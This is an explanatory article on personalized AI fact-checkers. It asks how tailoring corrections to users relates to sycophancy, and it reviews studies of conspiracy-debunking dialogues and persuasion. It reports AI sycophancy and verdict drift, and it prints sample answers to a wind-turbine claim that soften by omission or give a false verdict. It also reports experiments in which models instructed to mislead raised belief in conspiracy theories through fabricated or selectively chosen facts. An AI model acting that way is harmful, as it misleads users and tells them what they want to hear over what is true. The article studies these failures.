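# Can personalized AI fact-checkers correct beliefs without becoming sycophantic?

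## What a personalized fact-checker does and where agreement can enter

A fact-checker assesses whether a factual claim is true and publishes the assessment with the evidence for it. Until recently, fact-checkers were mostly journalists, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do part of the work. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) describes social media companies moving from human fact-checkers to chatbots on their platforms. On X, for example, a user can mention Grok or Perplexity under a post and get a reply.

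Unlike a published article, a chatbot can also fit its answer to the person asking. It can use the conversation or a profile, a stored or supplied description of the user that the model reads before it answers. Whether this leaves the user better informed depends on which part of the answer changes, the verdict or the delivery. The verdict is the judgment on the claim (true, false, misleading or unverifiable) and its stated confidence. The delivery is everything else, such as the order of the evidence, examples, named sources, tone, length and reading level.

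Suppose a cattle rancher opposes a proposed wind farm near his land. He sees a post claiming that a turbine never generates as much energy as it took to build, and he asks a chatbot whether that's true. The chatbot could reasonably tailor its explanation to him by talking about steel, diesel and pasture, but his being a rancher is no good reason for it to reach a different conclusion about turbines.

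### Corrections before chatbots

A correction tells people that a claim is wrong and usually gives the accurate information. Researchers had tested corrections for years before chatbots could write them, with fairly encouraging results. In the studies that He and colleagues review, people of all parties generally move toward the truth, though a few experiments found that warning labels on Facebook and Twitter worked less well on Republicans. Africa Check, a fact-checking organisation, also reported that accurate beliefs generally rose in experiments in several countries, whatever people's politics, and that some of the gain remained about two weeks later.

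Corrections change most people's beliefs only partly. Psychologists call the tendency to keep relying on misinformation after a correction the "continued influence effect", and *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* cites considerable evidence for it. Short corrections can have very little effect. In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom real Facebook posts about COVID-19, some with a brief comment from another user debunking the post. The comments lowered belief in the false posts by between 0.01 and 0.16 points on a four-point accuracy scale, and only one of the six comparisons was statistically significant. Linking to a news organisation's fact-check added no significant benefit. The effects were small partly because British participants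 hardly believed the false posts to begin with.

Much of the public discussion took the gloomier view that corrections make things worse. The idea goes back to five experiments that the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran with undergraduates in 2005 and 2006. Students read mock news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim, and some versions included a passage debunking it. In two of the experiments, the debunking increased belief in the claim among the students most inclined to accept it, a result that became famous as the "backfire effect".

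The backfire effect has not held up well as a general rule. *Processing political misinformation* recounts that a correction about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction backfired among conservatives in 2005, but that conservatives updated correctly in 2006. Its own two experiments found no backfire either. Nyhan himself concluded in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021) that such effects are extremely rare. In *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* (2026), Wack, Allan and colleagues showed 680 people in the United States, France and South Africa true and false posts about the 2024 Paris Olympics, and questioned them again after the Games. Some posts were about transgender athletes, an identity-laden topic on which backfire would be expected. The estimated backfire effect was 0.048 standard deviations,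 with no evidence that it differed from zero. However, people who had seen a fact-check became slightly more likely to think that *others* believed the debunked claim.

Corrections work, but false beliefs still persist, and Nyhan attributes much of this to corrections fading and failing to reach people. When Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, belief that he was born in the United States rose at once, then fell back to its earlier level by 2012. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. A rancher who puts his question to a chatbot solves the problem of reach himself. The remaining problems are that corrections only partly change beliefs and that their effects fade, and personalization might improve both.

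### Three forms of personalization

**Belief-specific tailoring** means answering the particular reasons a person gives for a belief. If the rancher writes that a turbine can't possibly generate as much energy as was used to make its steel, the chatbot responds to that claim. It needs no other information about him. Chatbot dialogues have reduced belief in conspiracy theories, as He and colleagues note. A weakness of this method is that a user who explains why he believes something also reveals which answer he would like.

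**Identity tailoring** adapts a correction to a person's demographics, politics, values or personality. Here the chatbot would bring up cattle and pasture because the profile describes a rancher, even if he had never mentioned them. The chatbot has to guess what such a person finds convincing, and this can turn into guessing what he wants to hear.

**Political matching** gives people a fact-checker whose persona or sources share their politics. He and colleagues built a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot on the same underlying model. They instructed each to reflect its ideology and limited its searches to news outlets on its own side, plus a few fact-checking sites where possible. Both had to give a verdict label (True, False or Unverifiable) before any explanation. The label separates the verdict from its delivery, but the limit on sources affects the evidence the chatbot finds before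 it reaches a verdict. A chatbot that can search only one side's outlets may find different evidence and therefore reach a different verdict, even without being sycophantic.

### Four answers to the rancher

The rancher's question has a well-studied answer. Victoria University of Wellington's *If NZ wants to decarbonise energy, we need to know which renewables* (2025) defines energy payback time as how long a technology must run before the electricity it generates equals the energy that went into it. Pincelli, Hinkley and Brent (2024), in *Developing onshore wind farms in Aotearoa New Zealand*, calculate it as

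payback time = D / (E/η − M)

where D is the energy needed to build the wind farm, run it and deal with it at the end of its life, E is the electricity it generates in a year, η is the efficiency of the grid, and M is the energy that operation and maintenance take each year. Dividing E by η converts the electricity into the amount of fuel the grid would otherwise have needed to supply it.

The estimated energy payback time for a 176-megawatt wind farm under construction in New Zealand is 0.4 to 0.5 years, a favourable figure because New Zealand is unusually windy. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Lebenszyklusanalyse der Stromerzeugung mit Windenergieanlagen* (2025), a briefing by the German parliament's research service, gives 2.5 to 4.5 months for three types of German site. When calculated with the Danish electricity mix, payback for the same turbines takes 5.9 to 10.7 months, because Danish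 electricity needs about half as much primary energy per kilowatt-hour and each unit of wind power therefore replaces less fuel. These figures also assume good wind, with turbines on land producing the equivalent of at least 2,800 hours of full-power output a year, while the German average is nearer 1,800. Even the slowest figure, scaled to average wind, is under two years, and manufacturers put the average working life at 20 to 25 years. The claim that turbines never repay their energy is false, and a fact-checker can say so with high confidence.

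A generic correction, written without any information about the reader, might run like this:

> This claim is false. On a reasonable site, a wind turbine usually takes no more than about a year, and often no more than six months, to generate as much energy as went into building it. Turbines typically run for 20 to 25 years. On a site with very little wind, a turbine could take far longer to generate that much energy, or never do so.

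Now the chatbot uses the profile, and the rancher's remark about steel, for the delivery only:

> The claim is false, though you're right that the steel takes a lot of energy. A two-megawatt turbine contains about 260 tonnes of steel, which takes about 170 tonnes of coking coal to make. That energy is like what you put into a calf before you sell it. On a reasonable site, the turbine usually generates as much energy as went into it within about a year, often within six months, and it typically runs for 20 to 25 years. But a turbine needs wind as pasture needs rain, and on a site with very little wind, making up that energy could take far longer or never happen. Whether a wind farm belongs next to your land is a separate question.

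The verdict, the payback figures and the caveat about poor sites are the same, but the order and the comparisons are different. The answer also includes an acknowledgment that he is right about steel.

The next version softens the answer by omission:

> That depends heavily on the site. A two-megawatt turbine contains about 260 tonnes of steel, and making that steel takes about 170 tonnes of coking coal, mined and transported using fossil fuels. In a poor location, a turbine may never generate as much energy as went into it. Published estimates vary with their assumptions, so it makes sense to check the developer's figures carefully.

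It is hard to find a false sentence there, but the word "False" is gone, and so is the payback time on an ordinary site, the one fact that answers his question. He would probably think the post was right.

The post was made in much the same way. Full Fact's *Overblown* (2019) traced it to an essay by the scientist David Hughes, in a book edited by Thomas Homer-Dixon. Hughes listed the steel and coal that a wind turbine requires, and wrote that a turbine could make up for them in three years or less at a good site but might never do so at a poor one. Whoever made the post kept the tonnages and the line about a windmill spinning "until it falls apart", but cut the part about good sites. Homer-Dixon printed the passage with the missing words restored in brackets in *No . . . I did not say wind energy is ‘Idiot Power’*.

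The last version gets the verdict wrong:

> That's true. Once you add up the mining, steel, concrete and diesel, a turbine takes more energy to build than it will ever generate.

This is the worst of the four for the rancher but the easiest to catch, because anyone with the German figures can see that it is wrong. The softened answer, though, would pass a sentence-by-sentence check.

### When agreement is a fault

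Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user where the facts call for correction, qualification or resistance. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, call this *inappropriate* agreement. Agreement is appropriate when the user is right. If the rancher says that steelmaking burns a great deal of coal, or that a turbine on a windless site may never pay back, a fact-checker should confirm it. If he says that a wind farm would spoil the valley, he is expressing a value, which a verdict of true or false does not fit. A test that counted every "yes" as sycophancy would penalise a model for accurately confirming what users get right.

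In their grading method, a language model therefore labels the claim first, for example as valid, invalid, contested or value-based. It then places the response on a seven-step scale that runs from strong challenge, through neutral and omission, to explicit validation. The inappropriate agreement rate is the share of answers that endorse, or fail to challenge, a claim that warrants challenge. On the seven-step scale, the generic answer and the rancher's tailored one are both strong challenges, and the wrong verdict is explicit validation. The softened answer would fall around omission or implicit validation, and it also counts as a failure because the rancher's claim is invalid.

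Their list includes other subtle forms of sycophancy besides omission. A model can match the user's certainty, answering "probably not" to a rancher who writes "there's no way" when it would have answered "no" to a neutral question. It can also hedge or create false balance, in this case by presenting life-cycle studies and a Facebook post as two sides of an open debate.

All of these can produce verdict drift, which is a change in the verdict on the same claim and evidence caused only by information about the user. Confidence is part of the verdict, so a change from "false" to "it depends" is drift even if every sentence is accurate. Detecting drift requires asking the same question with and without the profile, because a chatbot that gives everyone the softened answer about turbines is a poor fact-checker but is not reacting to the rancher's profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues made that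 comparison across 14 models and found that a matching profile placed directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points.

### Why lower belief in false claims is not enough

A fact-checker that made people doubt everything would score very well on the obvious measure, which is how far belief in false claims falls.

Truth discernment is how much more a person believes true claims than false ones. Suppose the rancher rates two claims from 0 to 100. He gives 80 to the false claim that turbines never repay their energy, and 90 to the true claim that a turbine on a very poor site may never do so. His discernment is 10 points. A chatbot that leaves him suspicious of all claims about wind power might lower these ratings to 50 and 60. His false belief has dropped by 30 points, but his discernment is still 10, so he is no better at telling the two claims apart.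 A chatbot that lowered the false claim's rating to 50 and left the true one's at 90 would raise his discernment to 40.

Studies have found changes in belief in both true and false claims. A review by He and colleagues covers evidence of a "tainted truth" effect, in which mistaken warning labels lower trust in accurate content, and an "implied truth" effect, in which people believe unlabelled false content because other items carry warnings. Neither effect is inevitable, and Altay and colleagues found no such spillover from the short comments they tested. Fact-checks can also help mainly with true claims. In the Olympics study by Wack and colleagues, they improved judgments of true statements by 0.71 to 0.91 standard deviations, and the improvement lasted. The researchers would have missed this if they had asked only about the false posts.

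The inappropriate agreement rate needs to be paired with a second measure for the same reason. A model that disputed everything its users said would score perfectly on it, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues count strong challenges to valid claims separately, as inappropriate pushback.

More convincing delivery can also reduce discernment when the fact-check is wrong. In experiments by He and colleagues, people changed their trust in headlines after wrong or inconclusive fact-checks as well as correct ones. If tailoring makes the rancher more likely to accept whatever the chatbot concludes, a well-tailored wrong answer will leave him worse informed than a poorly tailored one.

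## Experiments on answering a person's own reasons

Most of the evidence on tailoring corrections to a person's specific beliefs comes from studies of conspiracy theories, which psychologists have often considered the false beliefs hardest to correct. A common explanation is that these theories meet psychological needs, such as control or certainty, so evidence does little to change people's minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, proposed a simpler explanation, that earlier debunking had been too general. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people can hold the same theory for different reasons, so a standard rebuttal may not address what convinced either of them.

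### The 2024 dialogue study

The participants were American adults from an online survey panel. They described a conspiracy theory they found credible and then, on a second page, the evidence or events behind their belief. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarised each answer in one sentence. Participants rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers analysed only those who rated it 50 or higher.

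About 60% of participants were then randomly assigned to discuss their theory with the model. The control group talked with the same model about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. In the treatment group, the model's instructions included the theory, the person's reasons for believing it, their rating, and a directive to argue them out of the belief. The written reasons also served as the person's first message, so the model could address them directly in its opening reply. It had no internet access and relied on what it had learned in training. After three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average, everyone rated the same sentence again.

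In the first experiment, discussing the theory lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation did. Belief in the treatment group fell by about 21% of its starting level, and 27.4% of that group ended below the midpoint, against 2.4% of controls. In the second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points and belief fell by about 19%. These are large effects for a correction, but most people still believed their theory afterwards, though less firmly. Belief changed least, by 5.8 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview.

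The researchers contacted the first experiment's participants again after ten days and two months, and found no significant rebound in belief. This is unusual, given how quickly belief in Obama's American birth fell back after he released his birth certificate. The conversation also reduced belief in theories it had not covered. Average belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories fell by 3 points in the treatment group and was still 2.5 points below its starting level after two months. Among controls, it rose by 1.6 points.

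To check whether the model persuaded people with invented facts, the researchers hired a professional fact-checker to assess all 128 claims in a sample of conversations covering 11 topics. The fact-checker rated 127 of them true, one misleading and none false. This is reassuring about individual claims, but the softened answer to the rancher would also have passed such a check. The researchers had instructed the model to argue against whatever theory people named, and 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra programme. These participants' belief rose by an estimated 6.5 points on average, but there were so few of them that the confidence interval runs from −39 to +52, which is too wide to show whether the conversations raised or lowered belief.

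According to Bittel, in *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, the effect was four to five times as large as the team had expected, and they rechecked the data. Some errors remained. In June 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the article, issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers while a journal looks into a problem. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the screening rules in the article differed from those in the analysis code, and that a merging error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers' corrected archive of September 2026, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, has 2,044 believers with ratings before and after the conversation, compared with 2,190 in the original abstract. The fall in belief is still about 20%. The more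 detailed figures above come from the original article.

Nyhan, whose early experiments made the backfire effect famous, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

Results from the public are less clear. Costello's team put the chatbot online as DebunkBot, and Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, analyzed the data that visitors agreed to share. After the conversation, 61% were less certain of their theory, 23% had not moved and 17% were more certain. The website had no control group, and some people's ratings would have gone up whatever they had talked about, so the 17% should not be read as a backfire rate. The visitors were also mostly highly educated Democrats, and some did not believe the theory they typed in at all.

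### Removing one ingredient at a time

A chatbot could persuade people through more than the evidence it presents. It is polite and tireless, it writes at length, and people may take it for a neutral authority. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these features one by one. In the first experiment, 1,290 believers went through one of eight versions of the procedure with GPT-4.

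| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original procedure) | 10.9 |
| The model had to inform, without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| The model had to keep its replies short, which halved them | 13.8 |
| Participants heard that this was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants heard that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The sentence they rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 |
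| They rated their belief before setting out their evidence | 10.3 |
| The model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version, without evidence, did clearly worse than the original. The model still told people that their theory was false, but then used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In nine out of ten opening messages, it asked them to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. The abstract of *Just the facts*, an earlier version of the paper with 1,297 participants, described this as a null effect. The newer analysis found a small fall in belief of 3.8 points. Some of that fall may not be due to the conversation, because in a second experiment belief also fell by 1.4 points among people who chatted about an unrelated topic.

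The similar results for the other versions are less precise than they look in the table. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the total effect. Telling people that the AI is trying to change their minds might well reduce the effect by a few points, and an experiment of this size would miss it.

Still, warmth can be ruled out as the main reason belief fell. When the model had only to inform, it did far less to validate people and find common ground, yet belief fell about as far as before. The same happened when it had to be brief, and dropped most of the social material but kept the evidence. This matters for sycophancy because a chatbot can apparently correct people without flattering them.

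The AI's perceived authority does not explain much of the effect either. The effect was somewhat larger among people who trusted AI, but was still 10.7 points among those with fairly low trust. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found comparable reductions in belief when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

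The second experiment in *Just the Facts* used a newer model, GPT-5.2, with 903 people. The full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, and a single message tailored to the person's belief lowered it by 11.8, so most of the effect did not require a conversation.

None of these versions took away the person's own reasons. One left them out of the sentence that people rated, but the model could still see them and the conversation was the same. The single message also answered the person's particular belief. The experiments therefore isolated the effect of evidence but not of tailoring. To isolate tailoring, the researchers would have needed a group that received equally strong evidence from a model that knew the theory but not the person's reasons for believing it.

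The analysis of what the model wrote can't separate the effect of good evidence from the effect of aiming it at the participant's own claims. Conversations that scored higher on "facts and evidence" changed beliefs more, but that score includes rebuttals of the participant's specific claims. Costello and colleagues list personalization among the things future experiments should vary.

### Fresh events and old prejudices

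If the method works by supplying evidence, it should work less well when little evidence is available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested it within days of two shootings: the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Among Americans with conspiratorial views of these events, talking to the model lowered belief more than an unrelated chat did, by 7.0 points after the first shooting (472 people) and 7.5 points after the second (1,042 people). These effects are roughly half the size of the effect in the 2024 study, which fits the evidence explanation, although the samples and models also differed.

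In the conversations about Trump, the model had few facts to use because almost nothing was publicly known about the gunman's motives. It relied less on facts and logic than in its conversations about classic theories, and spent more time on what was still unknown and how to find reliable sources. This is encouraging for fact-checkers because it suggests that telling people there's no evidence yet for a claim can also change their beliefs somewhat.

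The later effects were mixed. Two months later, police found a second gunman near Trump. People who had discussed the first attempt with the model had about half the odds of believing that most people would never learn the truth about that incident. The Kirk conversations had no detectable effect on beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church that happened soon afterwards. They left general conspiracy beliefs about 3 points lower a month later, though this was only just statistically significant.

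Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a harder test in another way, because they are centuries old and closely tied to prejudice. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues split 1,224 American believers into three groups. One group talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to debunk their belief, another talked to the same model about working from home, and the third only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated one and by 9.3 points more than the statement. The statement made the researchers' opinion equally clear, so people were not just saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

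The effect was weaker among the most antisemitic participants. It also lasted less well than the 2024 study would suggest. The researchers estimated that 49% of it remained after about five weeks. People who had debated the model kept most of their change, with average belief falling from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 just after it, then rising to 70.3 at the follow-up. Much of the apparent fading came from the comparison groups, whose belief had drifted down without any debunking. The effect therefore looks more durable when compared with people's starting beliefs than with the control group, but the control group comparison is the fairer measure of what the conversation did.

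### The same method with the verdict reversed

In all of these experiments the model argued for the accurate side. But in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were *uncertain* about a conspiracy theory and told a model to argue either for or against it, with permission to lie.

A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The difference between the increase and the decrease was not statistically significant for either version. Debunking had some advantage in producing large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared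 with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In a later experiment, debunking also changed people's willingness to post about the theory on social media much more than arguing for the theory did.

But the participants preferred the model that misled them. They rated its arguments as stronger, its information as newer and its manner as more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after using it. The researchers suggest that this may be because people had picked theories they half believed, so the misleading model affirmed their judgment while the other challenged it. User satisfaction is therefore a bad measure of whether a fact-checker is informing people.

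False beliefs of this kind can at least be corrected. After the first experiment, another conversation rebutted the false claims, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level.

The third experiment tested a simple safeguard by instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The model then raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for the theory, but still lowered it by 11.0 points when it argued against. The share of false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for the theory, it did not do so, and often argued against the theory as it went through the facts.

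This is a good result for one line of instructions, but belief in the theories, which were overwhelmingly false, still rose by 4.6 points. The model raised belief largely with true statements, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, much as the turbine post did. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5.1 points with the accuracy instruction and by 10.7 to 11.5 points without it. So a record like 127 true claims out of 128 is weak evidence that the conclusion is right.

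The effect also depends on the model. In the fourth experiment, the researchers again let the models invent evidence and compared four systems from different developers. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in it by 23.2 points, Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 and Grok 4 by 20.9. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists an order to mislead.

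### Arguments without a profile

Participants in the 2024 study had answered questions about their age, religion and politics, but the model did not receive their answers. The DebunkBot system prompt that Dollman quotes contains the theory and the person's belief rating, and the person's reasons follow as the first message. With the same method, the rancher would have to mention the steel but not the cattle.

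In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, the effect on beliefs did not differ significantly by party, religiosity, education or age. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, answers tailored to both Republicans' values and their claims about the 2020 election worked no better than answers tailored only to their claims.

The person's reasons quite plausibly matter, though nobody has isolated their effect. In the antisemitism study, 112 people discussed the "Great Replacement", the theory that powerful groups are deliberately replacing white populations. Only one participant made each of 60% of the supporting claims, so no generic correction of a readable length could cover them all. The conversations about the Trump and Kirk shootings also beat a fixed list of facts, by 5.6 and 6.5 points, but the list lacked back-and-forth argument as well as tailoring.

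Relying on my guess in place of the missing experiment would be risky, and there is at least one reason to expect tailoring to have drawbacks too.

Dollman tried DebunkBot on the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and found that it kept reacting to the points he raised. It gave its most convincing evidence only when he asked for the single most damaging fact. This was one conversation, but the same problem could arise in others. A chatbot that answers only the rancher's point about steel might never mention the payback time.

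These experiments also give the model very little opportunity to be sycophantic. DebunkBot's prompt describes the user's belief as "epistemically fraught" and instructs the model to argue against it, so the model reads the person's reasons without having to decide whether the person is right. An ordinary fact-checker has to make that decision after reading the same reasons and signs of conviction, which could sway its verdict.

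## Experiments on tailoring corrections to identity and personality

A chatbot that has the rancher's profile can bring up cattle before he does. To test whether that helps, researchers have to compare the tailored correction with a generic one of the same quality, on the same claim. Comparing it with no correction mostly shows that corrections work, and comparing it with one tailored to somebody else may only show that a bad fit does harm. Few studies include the generic version, and most of those that do are about opinions or donations, where there is no false claim to correct.

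There is some reason to expect a small gain. A profile helps only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are ranchers and half are teachers, and it has two accurate corrections to choose from. The first lowers belief in the false claim by 10 points among ranchers and 8 among teachers, and the second lowers it by 7 and 9. If everyone gets the first, belief falls by 9 points on average. With perfect profiles, each group gets the message that suits it better, and belief falls by 9.5. More generally,

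gain = mean over people of [max over messages of e(m, i)] − max over messages of [mean over people of e(m, i)]

where e(m, i) is the effect of message m on person i. If one message is best for everybody, the gain is zero, however much the chatbot knows about its users.

Real profiles also contain mistakes. In this example, people with the wrong profile get the message that suits them worse, which lowers belief by only 7.5 points on average. If a share p of the profiles is wrong, the average effect is 9.5 − 2p points, so once a quarter of them are wrong, the chatbot does no better than it would by ignoring the profiles.

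### Explanations for a demographic group

*MisinfoEval* (Gabriel, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to a personalized fact-checker. American crowdworkers used an imitation social media feed made of real headlines, some true and some false. A button under each headline opened a pop-up that labelled the headline true or false and explained why.

Generic corrections worked so well in the first phase, which had no personalization, that they left little room for a profile to improve accuracy. Before opening the pop-up, people judged about half of the headlines correctly. Afterwards, those who saw a generic explanation by GPT-4 got 94% right, while those who saw only the label got 79%. (These figures leave out people who never clicked the button.) A fixed sentence saying that an AI model trained on web data had checked the claim did nearly as well as GPT-4, at 91%.

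In the second phase, GPT-4 wrote explanations meant to appeal to a reader of a particular education, gender, race, age and political leaning. The researchers guessed these attributes from people's answers to survey questions about social and political issues, as a platform might have to. They then checked the guesses against what people reported about themselves, and counted an explanation as matched if at least 40% of its attributes were right, or two out of five for a full profile.

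On a four-point scale of helpfulness, people rated matched explanations 2.90 on average, generic ones 2.71 and mismatched ones 2.61. The difference between matched and generic was statistically significant. But only 49.5% of the personalized explanations were matched, and none got more than 60% of the attributes right. Weighting the matched and mismatched averages by their shares gives about 2.75 for personalized explanations overall, so a platform using these guesses for everyone would have gained almost nothing over generic explanations.

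Judgments of helpfulness are also subjective, so Gabriel and colleagues separately tested accuracy with 157 people and 150 claims. Readers of personalized explanations judged 85.89% of the claims correctly, while the comparison group judged 76.65% correctly.

It is not clear who was in that comparison group. The results section calls the second figure "non-personalized" accuracy, but the introduction says the comparison was with people who saw misaligned explanations. The appendix supports the introduction. GPT-4 wrote every explanation for one of two imaginary readers, both conservative white men aged 18 to 24, one "educated" and the other "uneducated". 105 people saw explanations written for the "educated" reader and 52 saw those written for the "uneducated" one. Together they account for all 157, so apparently nobody got a generic explanation.

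If so, the test compared people who resembled a young white conservative man with people who didn't. These groups may differ in how well they judge headlines, regardless of which explanation they read. The gap of 9 percentage points is therefore weak evidence that personalized explanations work better than mismatched ones, and it doesn't show whether they work better than generic ones.

The researchers also supplied the correct label each time, so GPT-4 never had to decide whether a headline was true. This kept the test focused on delivery, but it meant the experiment couldn't detect verdict drift. Even with the correct labels, a student who checked GPT-4's explanations for all 373 headlines found faulty reasoning in 24% of them. Readers' accuracy still rose steeply, and it rose almost as much with the fixed sentence, which contained no reasoning about the claim. Readers were probably following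 the label, and might have followed a wrong one too.

### A bot among peers, and models as readers

In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) tested a personalized bot on 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election. Each person rated, on a five-point scale, how much they believed a statement about immigration, inflation, overpopulation or fuel, and gave a reason. The control group then read the ratings and reasons of three other participants, while the treatment group read those of two others and a message from the bot. Everyone could then change their rating.

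A conventional machine-learning model first predicted which news outlets and which rhetorical style the person would prefer. The system then searched more than 70,000 articles from ten outlets on the left, right and centre. GPT-4o-mini summarised the relevant articles and rewrote the summary in the predicted style to produce the bot's message.

Beliefs moved towards the truth by 0.35 points in the treatment group and 0.10 in the control group. (One of the paper's tables swaps the two labels.) The result held across demographic groups and for both true and false statements. People also seemed to value the bot, since 70% followed it at least once when they could choose whose answers to keep seeing.

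But no group had an unpersonalized bot for comparison. The personalized bot had the correct answer for each statement and news articles to draw on. Replacing one of three fellow participants with such a bot would probably help even if it wrote the same message to everyone. The 0.25-point difference is the effect of the whole system, and how much of it came from personalization is unknown.

Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Debunking Effectiveness through LLM-based Personality Adaptation*, did include generic corrections, but used non-human readers. They started with 933 false claims that Full Fact had debunked, each with a short summary of the findings. Qwen3-32B, an open model, rewrote each summary for 32 personality profiles, covering every combination of high and low on the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness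 to experience.

The researchers then used three language models in place of readers. They told each model that it was a character with certain traits and asked it to rate, from 1 to 7, how persuasive that character would find a correction. Corrections written for the character's own profile scored highest on average, followed by those written for other profiles and then the generic ones.

These scores are doubtful evidence about people. Pratelli and Petrocchi (2025), in *Evaluating the Simulation of Human Personality-Driven Susceptibility to Misinformation with LLMs*, call it an open question whether models with such profiles can reproduce the differences that personality makes in humans. A model may have learned only a stereotype of what an "agreeable" person likes, and both the writer and the rater can draw on it.

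The generic corrections were also at a disadvantage because they were Full Fact's own, and language models tend to prefer text written by AI. Dell'Oglio and colleagues acknowledge this preference but argue that it doesn't matter, since a model wrote all of the personalized corrections. That's a fair defence of the comparison between matched and mismatched profiles, but not of the comparison with the generic corrections. A generic rewrite by Qwen would have been a fairer baseline.

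### A large test on political opinions

The most precise estimate of what a profile adds comes from research on political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. The model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

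The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways:

- They put the person's initial rating, and the reason the person had written for it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations that came with this information and nine further details, such as age, gender and party.
- They trained a second model to predict which replies would persuade a person with those details, and had it pick the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn.

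Without personalization, a conversation changed opinions by 8.5 points. Personalization added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the total effect. Estimates from the separate comparisons, which varied by experiment and type of model, ranged from −0.20 to 0.94 points. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people differ only a little in which messages persuade them, and when that is the case, a profile can't help much.

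The 0.43 points are not a pure measure of identity tailoring, because all three methods used the person's own reasons. In another comparison, covering more than 25,000 conversations with GPT-4o, giving the model only the person's rating and reasons in advance added 0.62 points. This is close to the experiment missing from the research on conspiracy theories, but it measures the advantage of knowing the reasons from the start. It probably understates how much the reasons matter, because a model that wasn't given them could still respond to them if the person raised them during the conversation.

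*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) cites two earlier studies of political persuasion as conflicting evidence on whether personalization helps. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 argued better than human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from tailoring messages to their readers.

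One possible explanation is that a live debate gives a model more opportunities to use a profile than a single message does. But that fits poorly with the later result of 0.43 points, which also came from conversations. Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers compared, since outperforming a human is different from outperforming the same model without the profile.

The debate experiment was also much smaller than the GPT-4o comparison. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, list 300 participants each for its personalized and non-personalized versions. The GPT-4o comparison had more than 25,000 participants and a standard error of 0.20 points. With 600 participants, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, and the experiment could reliably detect only gains of roughly 3.7 points or more. Small experiments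 that do find a significant difference also tend to overestimate it, so the GPT-4o comparison's estimate of 0.43 points is the better guide for opinions.

The meta-analysis can't settle the matter because only one of its 12 comparisons involved personalization, which came from the debate study. It pools seven studies with 17,422 participants and finds practically no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (g = 0.02, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect).

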